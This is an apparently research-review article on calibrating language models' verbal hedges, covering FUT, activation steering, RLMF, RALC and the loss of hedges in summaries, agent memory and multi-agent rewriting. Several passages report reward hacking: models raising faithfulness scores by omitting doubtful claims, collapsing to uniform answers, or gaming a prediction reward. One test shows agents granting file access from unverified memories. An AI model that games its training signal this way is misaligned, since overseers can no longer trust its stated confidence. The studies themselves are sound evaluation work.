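Suppose the question is where Ilse Marten was born, and four of the ten answers are Graz, three are Linz and three are Vienna. Each Graz answer agrees with three of the other nine, so the model's confidence in it is 0.33. The table gives "somewhat doubtful" for anything between 0.3 and 0.4. The training item therefore pairs the question with "It is somewhat doubtful that Ilse Marten was born in Graz."

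All ten answers go into the training data, as four items like this one and six that call Linz or Vienna "unlikely". A model that learned these items perfectly would still name Graz 40% of the time. If developers trained only on the most common answer, the model would learn to name Graz every time. Its confidence would rise to 1.0, and "somewhat doubtful" would no longer match that confidence.

Eikema and colleagues built the training data from 5,654 PopQA questions and trained three open models on it. They also tried a simpler version that adds the hedge as a separate sentence, such as "It is possible." The table shows cMFG on other PopQA questions.

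| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to hedge | FUT, hedge within the answer | FUT, hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of short factual questions, where OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77. Using a different list of hedges made little difference.

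With FUT, OLMo2 13B's choice of hedge carries information about its confidence. Its score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant medium hedge can get, but its hedges vary. The same mix of hedges used at random would have scored about 0.63, taking each hedge to mean the middle of its range in the table.

FUT lowered accuracy slightly. With the hedge inside the answer, OLMo2 13B's accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. Asking the untrained model to hedge had raised accuracy slightly on all three, but the scoring accepted any response that contained the right answer, which may favour responses that mention several candidates. Eikema and colleagues also compared 20 answers per question from before and after training, and found that the mix of answers differed only slightly more than it does between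 two batches from the same model.

The wording is less satisfactory. On PopQA, 54% of OLMo2 13B's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Someone who asks who directed the film is given a name and told that it is almost certainly wrong. This happens because the table assigns "impossible" to any confidence up to 0.1. If the ten sampled answers gave ten different dates for Marten's birth, FUT would teach the model to write that it is impossible that she was born on 12 March 1931. Low agreement among the samples is a good reason to call the date a guess, but not to rule it out.

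Liu and colleagues later ran FUT's published code on four other models as a comparison for their own method. Average cMFG* over ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%. They also found that FUT's hedges and sentence structures were repetitive, especially in longer answers. Some hedges were in the wrong place, as in "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." This is probably because "I don't know" contradicts no other answer, so the procedure would count it as a claim the model is fairly sure of and give it a strong marker.

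### Steering the model towards doubt

Fine-tuning changes the model permanently. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead steered the model's activations while it answered. They prompted a model to express doubt, had a judge score how doubtful its answers sounded, and calculated the direction from the questions with the most and least doubtful answers, as in the intervention test.

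Adding this direction to the activations made the three tested models sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. Directions from three question sets were similar, particularly from the middle layers onwards. This suggests that the models represent "sound doubtful" in much the same way whatever the question.

To match the wording to the model's confidence, Ji and colleagues vary the strength of the push:

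push = variation among sampled answers − doubt in the wording

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The push has an upper limit and can't go below zero. If Marten's birthplace scores 0.8 for variation and 0.1 for expressed doubt, the push is 0.7, or the upper limit if that is lower. If Linnaeus's birth year scores 0 and 0.4, the push is zero, so the needless hedge stays. The method can therefore add missing doubt but can't remove unfounded doubt.

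The table shows averages over three sets of short factual questions, before and after steering. A confident error is a wrong answer that expresses little doubt. The correlation is between the doubt in the wording and the variation among sampled answers.

| Model | Confident errors | Correct answers | Refusals | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 0.34 → 0.55 |
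| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 0.28 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 0.32 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 0.60 → 0.76 |

Much of the drop in confident errors comes from refusals. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of confident errors fell by 10.1 percentage points, and its rate of wrong answers, hedged or not, fell by 6.7 points. The remaining 3.4 points came from adding hedges to wrong answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, slightly more than half of the drop came from added hedges.

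Disturbing the model in a random direction also helps a little. When Ji and colleagues replaced the doubt direction with random ones for Llama 3.1 8B, confident errors still fell by 4.4 points on average. On TriviaQA, the random directions reduced confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as much as the doubt direction, which reduced them to 19.0%.

Steering requires access to the model's activations, so outside developers can't use it on a commercial model. The steering direction also comes from activations at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer. It may therefore capture how doubtful the model tends to sound about Marten's birthplace in general, without distinguishing a doubtful answer, Graz, from an even more doubtful one, Linz.

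### Rewarding accurate confidence scores

Liu and colleagues developed reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which separates estimating confidence from putting it into words. The model learns to put a confidence score after each sentence, and another language model then turns the scores into hedges. "Metacognitive" refers to the model's ability to judge its own performance, which the method uses as an extra training signal.

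Training starts with a warm-up that teaches the model the format. The researchers took 200 questions from each of the ten datasets they later used for testing and sampled 21 answers to each question. They kept one as the training answer and used the other 20 to estimate the model's confidence in each sentence of that answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,800 of these examples.

The researchers also use the model to choose questions for the main stage. It answers PopQA questions and rates, from 0 to 100, how well its wording matches its confidence. They then take the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

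In the main stage, the model writes 32 answers to each question and earns a reward for each:

reward = 12 × faithfulness + factual calibration + correctness + 3 × format scores

Faithfulness is 1 minus the average squared gap between the score the model states for a sentence and its confidence estimated by resampling. Factual calibration compares the average stated score with whether the answer is correct. The method therefore still needs an answer key, although faithfulness has by far the largest weight. In early tests on PopQA, removing the correctness reward lowered accuracy from 39% to 27%.

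The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces an answer according to its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average for the 32 answers. RLMF adjusts this. It asks the model to predict how well its stated scores match its confidence, and compares the prediction with the share of sentences whose scores are actually within 0.10. If an answer's faithfulness is above average, its advantage becomes:

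advantage = (other rewards − their average) + (faithfulness reward − its average) × (1 + *Z*)

where *Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)². If faithfulness is not above average, there is no multiplier.

Suppose the model writes "Ilse Marten was a botanist" with a score of 0.95 and "She was born in Graz" with a score of 0.60. Resampling gives 1.0 and 0.40. Only the first score is within 0.10 of its resampled value, so the actual share of scores within 0.10 is 0.5. If the model predicted a share of 0.8, *Z* is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91.

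The answer's faithfulness is 0.979, which earns 11.75 points. If the 32 answers average 10.80 points for faithfulness, the difference is 0.95, and the multiplier raises it to about 1.80. A perfect prediction would have raised it to 1.89. The worst possible prediction for this answer, 0 or 1, would still have given a multiplier of 1.75. So the multiplier mostly strengthens the signal from any answer with above-average faithfulness, however well the model predicted it. A fixed multiplier of about 1.9 would be a useful control.

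The researchers also tried rewarding accurate predictions directly, but a model can earn this reward by stating poor confidence scores and predicting that they are poor. With this reward in place of the one for faithfulness, Llama 3.1 8B's cMFG* was 0.71. With both rewards, it was 0.79, about the same as the 0.80 from the multiplier in that comparison, but accuracy was 31% instead of 41%.

### What the reward achieves

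The table shows averages over ten datasets covering factual questions, science, mathematics and reading.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B cMFG* | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B cMFG* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, stated numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
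| RLMF, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The first three rows and the last show scores for hedges, and the other two show scores for numbers. On hedges alone, Llama therefore improved from 0.60 to 0.82. When prompted to express their doubt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

A model that uses the same well-chosen hedge in every answer can get a cMFG* of 0.75 or more, so Llama's 0.77 with plain reinforcement learning proves little by itself. The evidence for RLMF is better, because on PopQA the stated confidence of the model trained with it stayed close to the model's actual confidence at every level, including the low levels where FUT did badly.

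Liu and colleagues say that RLMF beats standard reinforcement learning by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3 8B, which scored lower after standard reinforcement learning than with no extra training. They report that standard reinforcement learning often produced gibberish after unclosed formatting tags, which may explain some of the gap. For the other three models, including two smaller versions of Qwen3, RLMF added 0.07.

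It is also unclear how much of Llama's gain comes from the multiplier. Plain reinforcement learning, without the warm-up or the self-chosen questions, averaged 0.78, and adding the multiplier did not change that. Only the multiplier and the self-chosen questions together raised the score above 0.78. The multiplier mattered much more for Qwen3 8B. After the warm-up, Qwen scored 0.51 with the self-chosen questions alone, 0.76 with the multiplier alone and 0.83 with both.

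Small changes to the formula had large and irregular effects. Replacing the squared difference in *Z* with the plain difference lowered Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.77. Raising the difference to the power of three-quarters, which penalises bad predictions more heavily, gave 0.62, but taking its square root, which is harsher still, gave 0.74. If harsher penalties caused the lower scores, the square root should have scored lowest. Training runs may differ a good deal by chance, in which case the 0.84 is partly luck.

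The claim that RLMF generalises from one dataset also needs a qualification, because the warm-up used questions from all ten. Without the warm-up, the per-dataset scores average about 0.69 for Qwen3 8B and 0.81 for Llama. Both are well above the untrained models, so much of the improvement carries over to datasets the model hasn't trained on, more clearly for Llama than for Qwen. The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by its score on PopQA test questions, so the PopQA results may be slightly too high.

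### Turning the scores into hedges

For the rewriting stage, Liu and colleagues sorted hedges by the average confidence people perceive in them, in steps of 0.05. The rewriter, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, receives the answer, 20 hedges that fit each sentence's score, and a description of the style and audience. It might turn a score of 0.40 for Marten's birthplace into "She may have been born in Graz, though I'm not confident about it." Developers can change the style later without retraining the model.

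The same Gemini model also judged how decisive the rewritten sentences sounded, so it was scoring its own hedges. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, since using GPT-5-mini or Qwen3 8B as the rewriter gave cMFG* scores between 0.79 and 0.84.

Three graduate students compared the rewritten answers with FUT's on 120 examples. They preferred the rewritten ones for variety (98%), naturalness (98%), helpfulness (95%) and suitability for the context (96%), with ties counting as half. These ratings mostly compare a capable rewriter with a small model trained on one sentence pattern. They don't show that the hedges were accurate, because the students didn't rate how well the wording matched the model's confidence.

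Varied wording can also introduce new claims. Asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the RLMF system gave three different answers in three attempts. One began "I vaguely recall that the producer might be tied to" a named company. The underlying score reflects only that the model's answers vary. "I vaguely recall" attributes the doubt to a faint memory, and neither the model nor the rewriter has any evidence for that. "Possibly" would have expressed the doubt without giving a reason for it.

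### How this training can go wrong

FUT's labels can become outdated, like any fixed examples of doubt. If a later update teaches the model that Marten was born in Linz, training on the old examples again would bring back its doubt about Linz. RLMF has less of this problem because its main stage estimates confidence from the current model, but its warm-up labels are fixed. Neither method keeps the wording up to date once training ends, so developers have to test it again after every update.

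PopQA also encourages a shortcut, hedging whenever a name is rare, because it has many questions about obscure films and people, and models' answers to these usually vary. To detect such shortcuts, Yona and colleagues suggest borrowing tests from research on introspection, such as checking whether a different model can predict the first model's confidence as well as the first model can. If it can, the hedges probably depend on cues anyone could see, such as a name's rarity.

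Training can close the gap between wording and confidence in the wrong way, by making the model more confident instead of teaching it to hedge. A model that sometimes answers that Marten was born in Graz could learn to say so every time, without hedging. Its wording would then match the consistency of its answers, so its faithfulness would be perfect even if Marten was born in Linz. Eikema and colleagues checked for this by comparing the mix of answers before and after training.

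For RLMF, the published Brier scores indirectly test whether the model's answers became uniform, because they compare its resampled confidence with whether its answers are right. If resampling a question always gave the same answer, confidence would be 1.0 throughout and the Brier score would equal the error rate, 0.59 for Llama and 0.43 for Qwen3 8B. The actual scores were 0.26 and 0.19, which rule out complete collapse, but answers to some kinds of question could still have become more uniform.

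A model may lose some of its uncertainty before any training on hedges. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary alignment training makes models favour one answer more strongly than they did after pre-training. A hedge that matches the aligned model's confidence would then leave out uncertainty that the pre-trained model had. They call for alignment methods that preserve that uncertainty.

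Leaving out doubtful claims also raises the score. In the RLMF example, the two-sentence answer about Marten has a faithfulness of 0.979, which rises to 0.998 if the model deletes the sentence about Graz. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found a similar problem with rewards for factual support. When the reward penalised unsupported sentences but not missing content, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The paper's remedy was to reward answers for covering the specific points each question calls for.

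With a separate rewriter, the final text can lack hedges even when the confidence scores are good. In Pham and Tran's system, the confidence attached to the model's notes had a calibration error of only about 0.01 to 0.05, yet most of Qwen's final answers had no hedge. A model trained to give numbers may also revert to unhedged statements whenever the software skips the rewriting step. Developers should therefore score the text that users see.

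### Contradictions inside a text

None of these methods trains a model to avoid contradicting itself. FUT hedges each claim separately and joins the results. RLMF scores each sentence separately, so it could give "She was born in Graz" a score of 0.40 and, two sentences later, "A street in her native Graz bears her name" a score of 0.90. The rewriter receives the whole answer, but its instructions forbid it to remove or alter any factual claim, so after hedging the first sentence it would probably leave "native" in the second.

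As of early December 2026, no published method seems to train against conflicts between a hedge and the rest of a text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey from November, names MetaFaith and RLMF as ways to make stated uncertainty more faithful, and neither checks one sentence against another.

The closest work concerns models that judge whether something complies with a set of rules. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), the model gives a verdict on each rule and an overall verdict, and part of its reward depends on whether the overall verdict follows from the individual ones in the same output. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on consistent examples tended to generalise poorly to new scenarios, which is a reason to try a reward instead of more examples.

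A similar reward for hedges would find claims about the same fact in an answer and compare how decisively they are stated. An answer that said "possibly born in Graz" (0.5) and later "her native Graz" (1.0) would lose the reward, unless it gave new evidence in between. Used alone, this reward would encourage the model to state both claims flatly or mention each fact only once, so training would also need rewards for faithfulness and for covering what the user asked.

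### Tests on new questions

A higher cMFG* can't rule out these failures, so a developer needs other tests, on questions that played no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep:

- **Equally obscure names.** Check that the model hedges less on little-known people about whom its answers agree than on equally little-known people about whom they vary.
- **Changed answers.** Run the swap test, replacing Graz with Nairobi.
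- **A second model.** Train a different model on the same hedged examples. If its hedges follow the first model's confidence just as well, they don't depend on anything only the first model could sense.
- **The mix of answers.** Resample before and after training, and compare both the spread of answers and the accuracy. A narrower spread without higher accuracy is a warning sign.
- **A new fact.** Teach the model where Marten was born, then ask again. The hedge on her birthplace should disappear, and the hedges on her birth date should stay.
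- **Omissions.** Count claims and refusals as well as scoring hedges, since a model can improve its score by saying less.
- **The finished text.** Score what the user sees, with a judge other than the rewriter, and report the correlation between wording and confidence.
- **Long answers and reasoning.** Eikema and colleagues and Ji and colleagues tested only short answers. Liu and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and limited most answers to 256 tokens. Gani and colleagues had to develop a new way to measure confidence in long reasoning, so good results on short answers say little about it.
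- **Repeated facts.** Ask for a biography that mentions Marten's birthplace twice, and check whether the second mention is as doubtful as the first.

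## Keeping hedges attached when text is rewritten

Suppose a model writes "Ilse Marten was a botanist, possibly born in Graz", which matches its confidence in both claims. An editor shortens this to "the Graz-born botanist Ilse Marten". Her birthplace is now stated as fact, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Language models make edits like this when they summarise documents, save notes or pass results to other models.

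### What paraphrases and summaries lose

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, rewrite the scientific sentences as news, and simplify the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. Its judgments matched the consensus of human raters better than a typical rater's did, although the raters often disagreed with one another.

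Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences, counting slight shifts. Rewriting them as news changed 44% to 75%, compared with 24% for published news versions of the same findings. Most models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them.

Larger models also had this problem, and they did not all err in the same direction. GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of its news rewrites, strengthening claims in 15% and weakening them in about twice as many. Checking only for missing hedges would therefore overlook many of its errors in news. When it paraphrased radiology sentences, it mostly strengthened the claims.

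Repeated rewriting can make the loss of hedges worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty lowered the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were about evenly split between too much certainty and too little.

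*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tracked individual diagnoses, along with qualifying words such as "possible" in "possible pneumonia", through summaries and patient-friendly rewrites of 1,200 clinical documents. The three models tested dropped about half the diagnoses or more. Of the diagnoses they kept, only 34% to 46% retained their original level of certainty, and 38% to 45% became definite. Explicitly telling the models to preserve hedges raised the best preservation rate to 63%.

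About a third of the pairs were firm denials such as "no pneumonia", so these rates cover denials as well as hedges. But when asked directly, one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time, so it could often recognise a hedge that it might still drop from a summary.

A summary can also overstate a finding without removing a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

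- from a specific group to a whole category
- from the past tense to the present
- from a description to a recommendation

In one case, a trial found that certain doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Such broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B than in the original abstracts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in model summaries as in summaries by human experts. Some of these changes may be harmless, since a past-tense result often holds in the present too. But the broader claims often contained "may" or "suggests", so counting hedges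 would not have caught them.

The two studies' results on remedies conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while temperature 0 reduced those odds by 76%. Belem and colleagues, who tested newer models and measured certainty instead of breadth, found that instructions helped somewhat and that temperature 0 made certainty shifts more common. Neither remedy is therefore a safe general fix.

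Some qualifications are already missing from the text the summariser is given. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), one model often rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. A faithful summary of an abstract can therefore overstate what the full paper supports.

### How memory turns hearsay into fact

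AI agents carry out tasks over several steps or sessions, and some use memory products that extract "facts" from conversations. A language model writes each fact as a short statement, which the software stores and a later search returns to the agent. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested what happens to doubt during this process, mostly with an agent that decides who may access company files. The agent's memory stated that an employee called Alice was an administrator, although she was only allowed to view files.

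The language model drops the hedge when it rewrites the conversation for storage. Search doesn't remove hedges, since a simple classifier could still distinguish hedged from unhedged statements in the numerical form that the software searches. A store that kept each message verbatim also kept its hedges.

Kwon's evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests. The five remarks used to test two products, mem0 and LangMem, contained no real hedge. One was "Just confirming Alice now has admin access after the reorg." Storing this as a fact removes the speaker, but the speaker hadn't expressed any doubt. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use hedges. Zep stored none of 12 "probably" statements as flat facts, but it stored 11 of 12 rumours and all 12 claims attributed to someone that way.

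Kwon also put differently worded memories directly in the prompt to see which hedges affected the agent's decisions. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted access. At the highest rate, 81%, the agent granted nearly every request that the false claim would have justified.

| Wording of the memory | Wrong grants |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% |
| The same claim, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% |
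| "Alice is reportedly an admin" | 68–81% |
| Rumour or hearsay, average of three wordings | 27–54% |
| "Unverified", "not confirmed" or "never checked" | 0–27% |
| "Probably", "may" or "might" | 0–13% |

The models therefore responded to most expressions of doubt but largely ignored "reportedly". Their explanations suggest two reasons. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B never discussed the hedge when they granted access. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of 19 cases that the claim was unverified, then granted access anyway. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, granted only 5% of requests across the three hearsay wordings, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

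The results in the last row vary by word. With "probably", GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 72B wrongly granted 40% of requests, which accounts for essentially all of their 13% average. They may have correctly treated "probably" as meaning more likely than not, but applied too low a threshold for a security decision.

Memories can also mislead without anyone planting a false claim. In some of Kwon's test conversations, Alice really had been promoted but later lost her new access. Mem0 and LangMem updated their records if the correction appeared in the same conversation, but if it happened elsewhere, they kept the old promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted about 70% of requests.

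Kwon tried four remedies:

- Adding an "unverified" tag to mem0's records reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model.
- Telling the agent not to trust the record prevented wrong grants, but the agent then referred every request to a person, even when the record was correct.
- Telling the memory's language model to keep hedges reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% for hedged hearsay. Confident statements remained usable.
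- Giving the agent a reliable staff directory to check eliminated wrong grants without referrals in the three models tested.

The third remedy is the most relevant to hedges, and it should be applied when the memory is written. The "system of record" result shows that it can't stop someone from entering a confident lie, though a second source can, unless it contains the same lie.

### Turning a stored probability into words

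Storing uncertainty as a number avoids losing a "probably" in a rewrite, but a model still has to put the number into words later. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on this step. Each task gave a model 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and another for how uncertain the prediction was.

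The researchers scored models on whether they matched stronger phrases to higher numbers, and deducted points for phrases a model never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. GPT-5.4's phrases also came within 0.08 of expert scales on average. But it scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. Giving the models summary statistics instead of the raw estimates did not help, which suggests that the difficult part was choosing the words.

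The uncertainty task was also somewhat artificial. For events with a probability near 50%, the standard deviation of the estimates ranged only from about 1.6 to 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might use much the same phrase for all of them. When the researchers scored the phrases against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

For Marten, a confidence of 0.4 in Graz might come from four matching answers out of ten or 400 out of 1,000. GPT-5.4 would probably choose a suitable phrase for 0.4, but it might not convey that the estimate from ten answers is much rougher. A stored confidence should therefore include the number of answers sampled.

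### Adding hedges after the answer

Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration (RALC), the method that Yeh and colleagues propose, adds hedges to an answer that already exists:

1. Estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, using its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct the estimate using questions with known answers.
3. Find hedges that readers associate with the corrected estimate.
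4. Have a language model rewrite the answer using those hedges.

The second step uses Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *w* and *b*, to past answers:

corrected confidence = σ(*w* × ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*)

Here *p* is the original estimate, and σ converts the result back to a probability. If *w* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.5, a confidence of 0.40 in Graz becomes 0.30, and a confidence of 0.95 in "botanist" becomes 0.86.

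For the third step, Yeh and colleagues had three small models rate each hedge in 20 sentences. The software selects the 30 hedges whose average ratings are closest to the corrected confidence. It then keeps the five whose spread of ratings also fits best and gives those to the rewriting model.

The tests of RALC covered five open models and three sets of questions. The table shows how much RALC reduced the calibration error of the wording when its correction was fitted on the same kind of question it was tested on.

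| Source of the confidence estimate | Exam questions | Reading comprehension | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the original answer | 38% | 43% | 40% |
| Token probabilities | 47% | 51% | 42% |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 50% | 59% | 45% |

Agreement among samples worked best. It also reduced the error by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different set of questions. The rewriting model's wording followed the numerical estimate less closely when the model received only the estimate and chose its own hedges than when the hedges were looked up.

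The improvement in the first row is less useful than it looks. Earlier tests showed that models' unprompted wording is only a weak guide to which answers are wrong, so much of the improvement probably came from making all the answers more tentative to match the model's average accuracy.

Platt scaling can't fix this because, with a positive *w*, it never changes the order of the estimates. A wrong answer that starts with higher confidence than a right one still has higher confidence after correction. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the initial estimate limits the result.

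The evaluation also favours RALC somewhat, since the same three models rated the hedges and judged the rewritten answers. RALC assigns one confidence to each answer, so a developer would first need to split up any answer that makes several claims.

### Repairing the text or training the model

When RALC uses sampled answers, it needs no access to a model's internal workings, so it can work with commercial models. But its best version needs about 22 model calls for every answer, to generate 20 samples, group them by meaning and rewrite the text. Training takes more work at the start, but a model trained to hedge directly can answer in one call. Repair therefore suits a small number of important texts or a model that the developer can't train, while training makes more sense for a busy chatbot.

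Repair gives developers more control over style because they can change the hedges without retraining the model, as with RLMF's rewriting stage. But the rewriter can also change the claims, so its output needs checking.

A hedge added afterwards is weak evidence of whether the original model can express its own doubt. It reflects either how much the model's answers vary or, after Platt scaling, how often similar answers have been correct. Anyone testing the original model has to score its answer before the hedge is added.

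The original model may also keep acting on its unhedged answer. If the software shows the user "possibly born in Graz" but keeps "born in Graz" in the model's context, the model could then enter Graz in a database. Developers should put the repaired text, or the confidence record behind it, into the context.

### Checking every rewrite against the same record

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for storing claims with their sources. Cao and Dou passed unsupported claims through five small models in turn. Only 31% of the claims kept their original meaning when the models received text alone, compared with 96% when each model also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history.

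The experiment can't show which part of the record helped. The models with records also had to return the claim in a separate field, which may have encouraged them to copy it. Mistral 7B returned all the accompanying information correctly only 65% of the time in that chain. Ordinary software should therefore carry the record from step to step, so no model has to reproduce it.

A confidence score alone may not be enough for the next model to decide what to do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a score doesn't show whether the doubt comes from weak evidence, an ambiguous request or a poor choice of tool. They propose passing on part of the first model's internal state. A short note giving the reason for the doubt is more practical when people also need to read the record.

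Suppose the original text about Marten is:

"Ilse Marten, a botanist, was possibly born in Graz in 1931. She reportedly studied in Vienna."

A model rewrites it as:

"Ilse Marten was possibly a botanist. Born in Graz in 1931, she reportedly studied in Vienna."

Both versions contain one "possibly" and one "reportedly", so counting the hedges shows no difference. Marking the scope of each hedge, as in the earlier annotation, shows three changes. In the table, the confidence figures come from the ten extra answers, and the newsletter is an invented source.

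| Claim | Source | Confidence | Original | Rewrite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | Model's memory | 1.0, 10 samples | Plain | "Possibly" | Weaker |
| She was born in Graz | Model's memory | 0.4, 10 samples | "Possibly" | Plain | Stronger |
| She was born in 1931 | Model's memory | 0.3, 10 samples | "Possibly" | Plain | Stronger |
| She studied in Vienna | 1994 newsletter, unchecked | Not estimated | "Reportedly" | "Reportedly" | None |

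A developer can build this check into the software:

1. **Store each claim separately.** Record its source, date, confidence, original hedge and any reason for doubt. Note how many samples the confidence is based on.
2. **Pass the record along with the text.** Instruct the rewriting model to keep the hedges, but don't rely on the instruction alone.
3. **Match the claims after each rewrite.** Mark each one as unchanged, stronger, weaker, missing or new. A judge can compare the two versions in both orders, as in Belem's study. Useful questions from *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) include whether a summary drops "may" or presents one source's claim as a broad consensus.
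4. **Check the breadth of each claim too.** "One newsletter mentions Vienna" should not become "newsletters mention Vienna".
5. **Compare with the original record.** Comparing only with the previous version would let small changes accumulate.
6. **Correct the text or reject it.** Change a claim's confidence only when there is new evidence, and record that evidence.

Here, the software would reject the rewrite and request another. "The botanist Ilse Marten, who reportedly studied in Vienna, was possibly born in Graz in 1931" would pass, because each hedge covers the same claims as before. If another model will act on the text, "may have studied in Vienna, according to an unchecked newsletter" would be safer, since several models in Kwon's tests treated claims marked "reportedly" as fact.
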